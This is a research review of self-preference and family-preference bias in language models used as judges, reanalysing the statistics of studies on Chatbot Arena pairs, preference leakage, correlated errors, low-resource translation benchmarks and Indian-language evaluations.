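*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024) gave an early estimate of how much a judge favours its own replies. GPT-4 judged pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. Each pair included one of GPT-4's own replies. When people had preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they had preferred the other reply, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The paper defines the bias as the difference between these rates, 0.52, the largest among the eight judges tested.

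The 0.52 figure makes the bias look larger than it probably was. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs (87.6%), and GPT-4 preferred it in 2,012 (89.9%), a difference of only 2.3 percentage points. Most of the 0.52 arises because GPT-4 usually won. GPT-4 disagreed with people on 268 pairs. If those disagreements had split evenly, 134 in each direction, it would have chosen its own reply exactly as often as people did, but the measured bias would still have been 0.41.

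Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour their own text because it is familiar to them. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, and most of the judges tested preferred low-perplexity text whether or not they had written it. The researchers couldn't check this for GPT-4 because they had no access to its token probabilities.

Familiarity also seems to matter between models of the same family. In the crossed experiment by Awuni and colleagues, no judge saw its own text, but judges still gave the typical token a probability of about 0.50 in replies from their own family, compared with 0.25 in replies from other families. Adding this measure of familiarity to a regression cut the coefficient for family preference by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, though the regression can't show that familiarity caused the preference.

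### Using human scores to separate quality from favouritism

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to account for the quality of each reply. Their regression has this form:

judge's score = judge's baseline + sensitivity × human score + self-preference + family preference + constant for the criterion + error

The baseline accounts for a judge that scores every model generously, and the sensitivity is how closely the judge's scores follow human scores. The self-preference term applies only when the judge wrote the reply, and the family term only when another model in its family did. In the paper's example, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-preference of 0.25. If humans score a reply at 0.5, the judge gives it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 when another model wrote it, and 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 when the judge wrote it.

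Nine models wrote 5,364 replies to 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored each reply on six criteria, such as completeness and helpfulness, and the same nine models acted as judges. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own replies. The two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. Claude and GPT judges also scored other models in their own family higher than the human ratings warranted, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

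The self-preference was around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. That is small, but most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so it could change which of two good models ranks higher. The main results held when the researchers controlled for length, removed the weakest models or replaced the human scores with scores from other model judges.

The human scores are still a weak point. Average agreement among the annotators was only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, partly because most replies received similar high scores. If 0.28 is the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of about

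3 × 0.28 / (1 + 2 × 0.28) = 0.54

The regression would then remove only about half of any real difference in quality, and the other half would look like self-preference. A model whose replies were 0.04 better than everyone else's would appear to have a bias of about 0.02. This might explain part of the result for strong models such as GPT-4o, and might explain why a weak one, Llama 3 8B, seemed to underrate itself. It doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of Claude 2, a weaker model from the same family.

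The result for Llama may not hold in other settings. Awuni and colleagues found a family preference in their Llama judge, although at 3.4 points it was the smallest of the four. Their judges had to compare two replies, and a slight preference can decide a close comparison even if it would barely change a score. To check their overall result against human preferences, they added the human verdict to the regression for the 248 comparisons where two annotators agreed. The family coefficient barely changed (from 0.370 to 0.382).

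### Deserved and harmful self-preference

Questions with known answers avoid the problem of noisy human scores. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and programming. To separate deserved self-preference from harmful self-preference, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right:

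deserved share = own right answers chosen / all own answers chosen

harmful rate = own wrong answers chosen / all own wrong answers

Qwen2.5-72B had a deserved share of about 97% on mathematics and a harmful rate of 86%. Both can be high because strong models are rarely wrong. For example, a judge's own answer might be right in 192 of 200 pairs and wrong in 8. If it chooses its own answer in 190 of the pairs where it is right and 7 of the pairs where it is wrong, its deserved share is 190/197, or 96%, and its harmful rate is 7/8, or 88%.

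Stronger models generally had higher harmful rates, most clearly on mathematics and general knowledge. Having the judge reason before giving its verdict lowered the rate.

But a high harmful rate doesn't prove that a judge favours itself. If Qwen's own answer to a problem is 12 when the correct answer is 15, it will probably choose 12 whoever wrote it. To show self-preference, a test has to include the same kind of mistake by another author.

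### What remains when another model makes the mistake

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added that comparison to four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They began with cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the reference, and asked the judge to choose again. Self-preference is the difference:

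excess = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing another model's worse answer

The null hypothesis is that a judge chooses its own wrong answers no more often than another model's. If it chooses its own wrong answer 50% of the time and another model's 45% of the time, only the 5 percentage point difference is evidence of self-preference. The other 45 points reflect the difficulty of the question, which the researchers call evaluator uncertainty.

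The table shows a selection of the results.

| Judge | Task | Chose its own worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | German–English translation | 23.3% | 8.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German–English translation | 42.4% | 3.1 points |
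| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

On average, evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method measured. If a judge underrated itself once uncertainty was accounted for, that average counts its self-preference as more than 100% explained, which offsets some judges that did favour themselves. Capping those cases at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

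About half the results remained statistically significant. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference, and the Qwen models were the most consistent. The samples for the strongest models are small, though, because those models made few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had only 50 wrong answers in general knowledge. Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before judging reduces self-preference once this control is in place. The results were mixed, and some Qwen judges favoured themselves more after reasoning.

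The control may remove a judge's preference for its own model family. The replacement answers could come from any model that had also failed, apparently including others in the judge's family. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen writing, it will also favour a replacement written by a smaller Qwen model, and the subtraction will remove that preference together with the uncertainty. Running the test once with replacements from the judge's family and once with replacements from other families would separate the two.

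### Which relatives a judge favours

Models can belong to the same "family" in several ways, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how much each one matters in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write replies to 30,000 prompts, then trained smaller "student" models on the replies. Judges compared the students in pairs. If GPT-4o favoured the student trained on GPT-4o's replies, and Gemini favoured the one trained on Gemini's, the judges' preferences had leaked into the students through the training text.

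The score is relative to the student's average win rate under the two judges. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the other model does, its average is 50% and its score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. The researchers then average the two students' scores. The table gives the results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Score |
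|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher itself trained on the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Training text seems to matter more than a shared developer. GPT-4o favoured a student trained on its replies more than GPT-4 Turbo did, even though the student is not a GPT model. The last row is less certain because its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and may have been less consistent, which would also shrink the score. The effect is not universal, since the score was close to zero between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

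The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, although a small classifier identified which of three students had written a reply 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the replies in a different style lowered the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The preference was weakest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger for subjective ones. This is a reason for concern about value labels, which are also subjective.

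Models can also belong to the same family because they share a base model, even when different organisations do the later training. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models that accept both images and text. Each model captioned 4,500 images in English, and all 12 scored every caption with and without human-written reference captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. The researchers adjusted the average scores for how generous each judge was, then compared how the judges scored each model's captions.

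Every model rated its own captions higher, relative to the other judges, than this adjustment would predict. Among four models built on Qwen, the judge favoured its relative in 9 of the 12 possible pairings. This is only suggestive, because 9 or more would go that way about 7% of the time if the results were independent and equally likely to go either way. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two of its successors, which had inherited parts of its training.

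These scores measure how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds. InternVL2.5 scored 3.02 for its own captions when judges had human references. The highest possible score with 12 judges is about 3.3, and a judge with a tiny bias can score close to that if the other judges nearly agree. The researchers also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other despite coming from different developers, so a judge's developer is an imperfect guide to which models it will favour.

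### Sharing mistakes without playing favourites

A judge can overrate models from its own family without favouring their writing. If the judge and the model it judges have learned the same falsehood, the judge will accept that model's mistake as correct. It would accept the same mistake from an unrelated model, but unrelated models make that mistake less often.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. Its largest data sets were multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's with 349 models and Helm with 71. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

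The effect on a judge is easy to work out if it uses its own answers as the answer key. Take 100 questions on which the author is right 60 times. The judge is wrong on 5 of those 60 questions and on 15 of the other 40, so it correctly accepts 55 answers. It also accepts any wrong answer that it shares with the author:

| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Wrong answers accepted (of 15) | Author's apparent accuracy |
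|---|---|---|
| 33%, random choice | 5 | 60% |
| 60%, the Helm average | 9 | 64% |
| 97%, two very close Llama models | 14.6 | 69.6% |

At 33%, the judge's two kinds of error happen to cancel. At 97%, a figure that Kim and colleagues found for two Llama models on Helm, the author gains almost 10 points. This calculation doesn't depend on the judge liking the author's style. In the real data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or with the same architecture. They underrated models more accurate than themselves because they marked some correct answers wrong.

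A shared developer is only part of the reason models make the same mistakes. On Helm, two models from one company gave the same wrong answer 2.2 points more often than other pairs, after accounting for accuracy. The rate rose by 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points, sharing an architecture added 7.6, and higher accuracy added 5. Choosing a judge from another developer helps, but it may help least when both models are among the best available.

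*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* connects shared mistakes to judges' verdicts more directly. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar two models are with a statistic like kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, given the models' accuracy. For example, two independent models that each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.52, or 52%, of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so it also captures near misses.

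Nine judges marked open-ended answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Much of this was because those models were more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

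Goel and colleagues use the term affinity bias for a judge's tendency to give similar models higher scores, but shared mistakes alone could produce those scores. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models are much weaker than today's, so the result can't show how similar current models' mistakes are.

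Roytburg and colleagues ran a check that helps to distinguish the two explanations. They repeated their test using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar. Where a judge still chose its own version more often, a shared belief in the answer could not fully explain the preference.

### Why shared mistakes matter more for value labels

Favouritism does obvious damage in a ranking because one author gains at another's expense. When Claude labels Claude's replies as warm or cautious, it isn't choosing between Claude and a competitor, and it is not clear which labels favouritism would make more common. Favouritism might lead a judge to label its own family's replies accurate or honest more often, but there is no obvious reason it would increase "cautious" labels more than "deferential" ones.

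A shared misreading can affect any label, but it is more likely to affect replies from the judge's own model family, because the same misreading influences which phrases those models write. If Claude wrongly treats a certain Hindi phrase as warm, it will use the phrase in replies meant to sound warm, and a Claude judge with the same misreading will label those replies warm. Another developer's model might rarely use that phrase, so the judge would make fewer such mistakes on its replies. In a crossed experiment, this would look like a family preference that depends on language, even though the judge does not favour its own family.

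An unrelated judge may make some of the same mistakes. Suppose 15% of Claude's Hindi replies are not warm but contain a phrase that can be misread as warm. A Claude judge that misreads all of them adds 15 percentage points to the measured rate of warmth. If an unrelated judge misreads 60% of them, it adds 9 points. Comparing the two judges would reveal the 6-point difference but not the 9 points of false warmth in both results.

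Evidence from another labelling task suggests that unrelated judges do share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label pairs of English sentences. They had to decide whether one sentence supported the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

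effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. For two judges with the same correlation it gives 1.4, so the second judge adds less than half a vote.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Kohli would have expected fewer than one such item if the judges' errors had been independent. About half of the errors on those items were false "contradiction" labels, although contradiction was the right label for only 16.5% of the whole set. Errors like these would distort a study of values, since every judge would overreport the same thing. People disagreed about many of the items, so some of these errors may be defensible readings, but a judge that consistently gives the minority label still changes the measured rate.

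None of these studies measured how a judge's treatment of its own model family changes with language. Only the translation data used by Roytburg and colleagues were designed to involve a second language, and other models rather than people decided which translations were better. The multilingual evidence on shared errors is also limited, and only very closely related models, such as two sizes of Qwen 2.5, clearly judged alike. It is unclear whether Sonnet 4.6 and the Opus models it labelled are that closely related. With labels from fluent speakers, researchers could count how many of Sonnet's errors an unrelated judge repeats in each language.

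## Translation tests that vary judge, author and language together

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, first posted in September 2025, Wenda Xu and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich varied judge, author and language in a single translation experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote test texts, translated them and judged the translations. The six translation directions involved Bemba (spoken mainly in Zambia), Aymara (Bolivia and Peru), Luo (Kenya and Tanzania) and Kurdish, with 200 texts per direction.

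The researchers conclude that self-preference grows in lower-resource languages because each model writes those languages in its own narrow style. The results only partly support this, since self-preference was strong in translations into English but weak or absent in translations out of it, and the proposed cause doesn't fit the results from judging alone.

### Writing the test and judging it

Model-written tests are appealing in lower-resource languages because few human-written ones exist. But a model that both writes a test and judges the answers may inflate its own score by including texts that suit its abilities and by overrating its own answers.

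Earlier studies had found both effects. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues) found self-preference, which it calls self-bias, in all six models tested. Its first author, Wenda Xu, is also the first author of the translation study. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models score too well on tests they wrote themselves, and attributed this to the models' choice of subjects, their writing style and wrong labels in the tests.

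The Google and ETH Zurich study separates the two effects by giving each model different roles:

- Test writer only: the model writes the source texts but does not judge the translations.
- Judge only: the model judges translations of texts that people wrote. These come from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages.
- Both: the model writes the source texts and judges the translations.

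The judge-only setting is closest to Anthropic's study, where people wrote the messages and Claude labelled the replies.

### The bias formula

The judges scored translations from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared the rankings. For each model, they calculated

self-bias = rank from its own benchmark − average rank from the other models' benchmarks

A "benchmark" here means the tests one model wrote, its judging, or both, depending on the setting. Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means a model ranks itself higher than its peers do.

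The table shows average ranks for translations from Bemba into English when each model both wrote the texts and judged the translations. The last column gives the result of the formula.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 | −0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 | −0.20 |
| Claude | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 | −0.62 |

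Claude's average rank was 1.17 on its own benchmark, 1.64 on Gemini's and 1.93 on GPT-4.1's, so its self-bias is 1.17 − (1.64 + 1.93) / 2 = −0.62. The average ranks in each column are well below 2 because the judges often gave translations equal scores, and tied translations share the better rank.

Every model came first in its own benchmark, by more than sampling error could explain. That alone doesn't prove that all three are biased, because one of them may be the best. GPT-4.1 is a strong candidate, because it ranked ahead of Claude in Gemini's benchmark and ahead of Gemini in Claude's. GPT-4.1 also gave itself almost the same rank as Gemini gave it (1.18 and 1.21), so nearly all of its apparent bias comes from the lower rank Claude gave it.

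### A fair judge can look biased

The formula treats the peers' ranking as the truth, although the peers may be biased too. Suppose three equally good translators, A, B and C, also act as the judges. A is fair and ranks all three joint first. B and C each rank their own translation first and the other two joint second.

| Translator | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
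| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

The fair judge gets the worst score partly because the other judges rank its translations lower, which makes its own ranking of them look generous. It also declares more ties, which improves every translator's rank, including its own.

Subtracting each judge's average rank before applying the formula corrects for the ties. The scores in the example become −0.33 for the fair judge and −0.83 for the other two. The same correction changes the Bemba results to −0.39 for Gemini, −0.36 for GPT-4.1 and −0.67 for Claude. Claude still has the largest bias, but GPT-4.1 no longer looks much fairer than Gemini.

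The peers' biases may explain some of what remains, but not all of it. Gemini was 0.21 ranks ahead of GPT-4.1 on Gemini's benchmark, while GPT-4.1 was 0.34 ranks ahead of Gemini on GPT-4.1's benchmark. At least one of these benchmarks must therefore favour the model that made it. This could happen even with fair judging if a model translates its own texts better.

Only people who know the languages could establish which translations were best. Mikhailov and colleagues, who had such people for Yoruba and Hindi, found that family preference was most noticeable in verdicts on naturalness and overall quality. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers of a major annual translation competition used GPT-4.1 as one of two model judges. They warned that such judging depends on how well the model knows the language, and said that human assessments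 would replace the automatic ranking.

### Judging alone produces the bias, but mostly in English

The next table gives average self-bias by direction. The figures for models in both roles are averages for Bemba and Aymara.

| Role and direction | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only, into English | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Judge only, out of English | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
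| Both roles, into English | −0.38 | −0.26 | −0.62 |
| Both roles, out of English | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Writing the tests affected self-bias less than judging them did. When the models only wrote the tests, Gemini's self-bias was −0.17 and Claude's was −0.09 for translation into English. For translation out of English, all three models' self-bias was between −0.08 and 0.05.

The researchers report that combining the two roles amplifies the bias. This is clear for Claude, whose bias when it filled both roles exceeded the sum of its biases in each role alone. Gemini's combined bias was larger than either separate bias but smaller than their sum. GPT-4.1 showed less bias when it filled both roles than when it only judged. The researchers caution against comparing these settings directly because people wrote the texts in the judge-only setting and models wrote the others.

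The judge-only results are the most useful for studying same-family judges, because all three judges read translations of the same human-written texts. They show that a model can favour its own translations even when it didn't write the test, and that this preference can change with the direction of translation.

But the bias was strong only when the judged translations were in English. When they were in a lower-resource language, GPT-4.1 and Claude ranked their own work slightly worse than their peers did. For a researcher who wants to know how a Claude judge treats Claude's Hindi, the results for translations out of English are the most relevant, because there the judge assesses text in the other language. Those results show little sign of self-preference.

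They don't rule it out either, because random errors by a judge that can hardly read Bemba would make its self-preference harder to detect.

### Does a narrow style explain it?

The researchers explain this by how the models write. In English, all three models have a large vocabulary and many ways to build a sentence, so their texts seem about equally varied. In Bemba or Aymara, each model falls back on a few patterns of its own, which may act as a fingerprint. The model that wrote a text translates these patterns better than other models do and judges them more favourably.

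#### Variety and repetition

To test this, the researchers measured each text's type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. All three models' texts had lower ratios than the human-written Bemba and Aymara texts, and Claude's had the highest of the three.

They then compared the models using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values:

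d = (average of model 1 − average of model 2) / pooled standard deviation

| Models compared | English texts | Lower-resource texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.08 | 1.49 |
| Gemini and GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

If the ratios follow bell curves, a d of 1.49 means that a random Claude text would be more varied than a random Gemini text about 85% of the time. At a d of 0.08, that figure would be barely above 50%.

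The researchers also measured how many short sequences of letters two texts share. In the lower-resource languages, texts by the same model were more similar to each other than to texts by other models. This pattern mostly disappeared in English. Claude's English texts, for instance, were about as similar to Gemini's (36.8) as to each other (36.9).

These measures give good evidence that the models' styles differ more in Bemba and Aymara than in English, but they don't show that a judge detects the difference or gives higher scores because of it.

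The most extreme habit was repetition. A text counted as degenerate if it contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences. By this measure, 22.3% of Gemini's texts were degenerate, as were 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts on mobile phones repeated the word "lurawinak" more than 50 times. When Gemini translated that text, it dropped the repetition and wrote a normal English sentence about using phones for various activities.

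The researchers suggest that this ability to repair its own repetitive texts inflates Gemini's scores, but the effect must be small. Going by the published percentages, the repetition in Gemini's 89 repetitive texts survived in 77 of Gemini's translations, 81 of GPT-4.1's and 84 of Claude's. Gemini's largest advantage is therefore seven texts out of the 400 it wrote. Even if Claude lost two ranks on each of those, its average rank would change by less than 0.04. GPT-4.1 showed no such advantage on its own repetitive texts. Claude, which never wrote a repetitive text, had the largest self-bias when it both wrote the texts and judged the translations.

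#### Filtering out similar texts

If a narrow style causes the bias, more varied texts should reduce it. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers selected the 50 most similar to the model's other texts, the 50 least similar and a random 50. The table shows self-bias in translations from Bemba and Aymara into English, with each model as both author and judge.

| Texts used | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
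|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Least similar | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Choosing the most varied texts instead of random ones reduced Gemini's bias by about a quarter and Claude's by only 3%, and hardly changed GPT-4.1's. The difference between the most and least similar texts was statistically significant for Gemini and Claude, so variety does affect the bias. But filtering can only choose among texts that a model has already written, so it would not remove a habit found in all 200.

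#### A misreading may explain more

The judge-only results are a bigger problem for the explanation. People wrote those source texts, so only the translations could carry a model's style. If judges favour a distinctive style, self-preference should be stronger in translations into Bemba, where the models' styles differ most, than in translations into English, but it was weaker.

Another possible cause is a mistake that the translator and the judge share. Suppose Gemini mistranslates a Bemba word for "river" as "lake". If it misreads the word the same way when judging, it will mark its own translation as correct and mark down GPT-4.1 for writing "river", so it would appear to favour its own writing.

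This would explain why a strong bias can appear in English translations of human-written texts. All three models read English well, so they are less likely to make this kind of mistake when the source is English. The explanation is incomplete, because a model that has learned the wrong meaning of a Bemba word should also misuse that word in its own Bemba and fail to detect the error. The judges' difficulty in reading Bemba might hide that effect.

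A different translation test indirectly supports the idea of a shared misreading. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and back. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then compared the original English with the back-translation and scored from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning had survived. The judges never had to read the other language. On a sample of 300 sentences, their average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional annotators.

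In that test, judges scored their own model only 0.035 points too high, and most of the effect came from the Google judge. If a preference for its own English were enough to make a judge favour itself, we would expect a larger effect. But Burkert and colleagues used different models and measured scores rather than ranks, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

A better test would give the Google and ETH Zurich judges a correct human translation of each Bemba sentence. If self-preference then fell sharply, misreading the source was probably its main cause, but if it stayed the same, style would be the better explanation.

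### Open-ended answers in four languages

Translation into English can't show how a judge treats long answers in the language being tested. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in English, Korean, Bemba and Aymara, using open-ended questions like those on Chatbot Arena. Each model again made a benchmark by writing prompts and judging the answers. The judging instructions covered accuracy, coverage, organisation, relevance, evidence and objectivity.

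| Language of the prompts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

Self-bias averaged −0.301 for Gemini and −0.125 for Claude across Bemba and Aymara, which implies about −0.22 and −0.07 for Aymara alone. The researchers conclude that self-bias is near zero in languages with plenty of training text and rises sharply in languages with less.

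That conclusion fits Gemini well and Claude less well. If these ranks are as precise as those for Bemba translation, the margin of error on each figure is roughly 0.1, so Claude's result in Aymara could be due to chance. The conclusion doesn't fit GPT-4.1 at all, since its self-bias was practically the same in English, Korean and Bemba. A bias that constant would barely distort a comparison between languages.

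The experiment also can't separate a judge's preference from the advantage of writing the questions. Gemini may have written Bemba questions that it was better at answering, so some of its higher ranking may have been deserved. A version with people writing the Bemba questions and models judging the answers would be more useful for studies of real conversations.

The translation experiment offers even less evidence about high-resource languages, because the translations were nearly perfect. From Chinese into English, Gemini's benchmark gave all three models at least 5.998 out of 6, and GPT-4.1's gave them at least 5.980. Claude's was a little stricter, giving Claude 5.633, Gemini 5.584 and GPT-4.1 5.542. Each model scored itself highest, but usually by a few thousandths of a point. With so few visible errors, a judge has little opportunity to favour any model, so the small gaps can't show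 that it would be fair on a harder task.

### Judges reading their relatives' translations

The three models also ranked translations by weaker open-weight models on the Bemba tests. One of the weaker models, Gemma 3 27B, comes from Google, as Gemini does, so the rankings can serve as a small test of whether Gemini favors models from its own family.

| Translator | Ranked by Gemini | Ranked by GPT-4.1 | Ranked by Claude |
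|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Mistral Large | 1.68 | 1.62 | 1.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.34 | 2.56 | 2.29 |

Gemini ranked Gemma almost exactly where the other two judges did. Gemma usually came first, which left Gemini little room to raise it, but Gemini did not rank Gemma's competitors lower either. The researchers conclude that a strong model can rank much weaker ones with little self-bias. The table also shows that a judge can strongly prefer its own work without favoring a related model.

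*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) found a similar result for a newer Gemini model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, when it compared the model's scores with those of two unrelated judges, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored its own translations 0.3 points higher than Grok did, a difference well within chance, and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek did. It scored two weaker translators, including the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 10 to 22 points lower than the other judges did.

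This result doesn't prove that newer judges are fair to themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be a strict judge in general, in which case it could be stricter than Grok on its own translations and still favor them. It might instead be better than the other judges at finding errors, and so mark down only the translations that contain many. Scores for strong translations by unrelated models would help distinguish these possibilities.

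### From Bemba translations to Claude's warmth

Claude's strong self-preference in Bemba translation is a poor guide to Anthropic's results for Arabic, one of the two languages in which Anthropic found Claude warmest, because Arabic has far more training text than Bemba. Burkert and colleagues put Arabic in the same top tier as Korean, with 0.65% of Common Crawl's text to Korean's 0.84%. In the open-ended test, Claude's self-bias in Korean was only −0.038, which is within the margin of error. On this evidence, a general preference for its own writing probably explains little of any difference between Arabic and English.

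Unlike a judge that labels values, a translation judge also has a source text to check, and its mistakes move a translation up or down a single quality scale. A labeling error such as mistaking courtesy for warmth might not affect a quality ranking. To look for such errors, researchers would have to run the same crossed design with labels for warmth and rigor instead of rankings.

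## Human and model judges compared in Indian languages

The translation study compared three model judges only with one another, so it couldn't establish which of them was right. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had people and GPT-4 judge the same replies. The researchers, from Microsoft and Karya, an Indian company that pays people for language work, collected about 90,000 human judgments in ten Indian languages. This was an early large comparison of its kind, and GPT-4 is far behind today's models. But GPT-4 also wrote some of the replies, so the published scores give a rare chance to check how a model judges its own replies in many languages.

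### What people and GPT-4 judged

Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. They wrote each language's questions separately instead of translating them. The study covered 30 models, 20 of them adapted to Indian languages, with 12 to 20 models per language.

In the pairwise task, a judge read two replies to the same question and picked the better one or declared a tie. In the direct task, a judge scored a single reply on how natural its language was (0 to 2), how well it did the task (0 to 2) and whether it avoided invented content (0 or 1), for a maximum of 5. Three people judged each of 21,690 pairs and scored each of 8,640 single replies. GPT-4 judged each pair and scored each single reply once, with similar instructions.

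| Task and questions | Kappa among people | Kappa between GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, all questions | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Pairwise, cultural questions | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Direct, all questions | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Direct, cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 agreed with people least in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi on the pairwise task, and in Bengali and Odia on the direct task. The direct results matter more for value labels, which are also pointwise.

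The pairwise figures make GPT-4 look a little better than it was, because Watts and colleagues compared it with the combined verdict of three people, which is less noisy than one person's verdict. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured this effect on part of the same data. The average correlation between model judges and people on task quality was 0.42 for individual people and 0.52 for the average of three.

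### Similar leaderboards

Watts and colleagues also ranked the models in each language, once from the human verdicts and once from GPT-4's. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.76 for the pairwise rankings, which means that about 88% of pairs were in the same order, and 0.65 for the direct rankings.

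A judge can rank models well even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. In Marathi, GPT-4's pairwise agreement with people was among the weakest, yet tau was 0.82. Each model took part in more than 200 comparisons per language, so many random errors averaged out. The models also differed widely in quality. People gave Llama-2 7B an average of at most 0.6 out of 5 in every language, while GPT-4o's averages ranged from 2.55 to 4.95. A judge can put such models in roughly the right order and still be unreliable for comparing performance between two languages.

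### Did GPT-4 favour GPT models?

Watts and colleagues calculated how far 11 models that covered most of the languages rose or fell in the rankings when GPT-4 replaced people as the pairwise judge. GPT-4 itself rose the most, by an average of 1.4 places. GPT-4o rose by 0.6 and GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.4. The researchers took this as evidence of self-preference.

The evidence is weak because Google's Gemma 7B, which has no connection to GPT-4, rose by 1.3 places. Some other quality of its replies must have led the judge to rank it higher. But GPT-4o had little room to rise, since people already ranked it first in seven of the ten languages.

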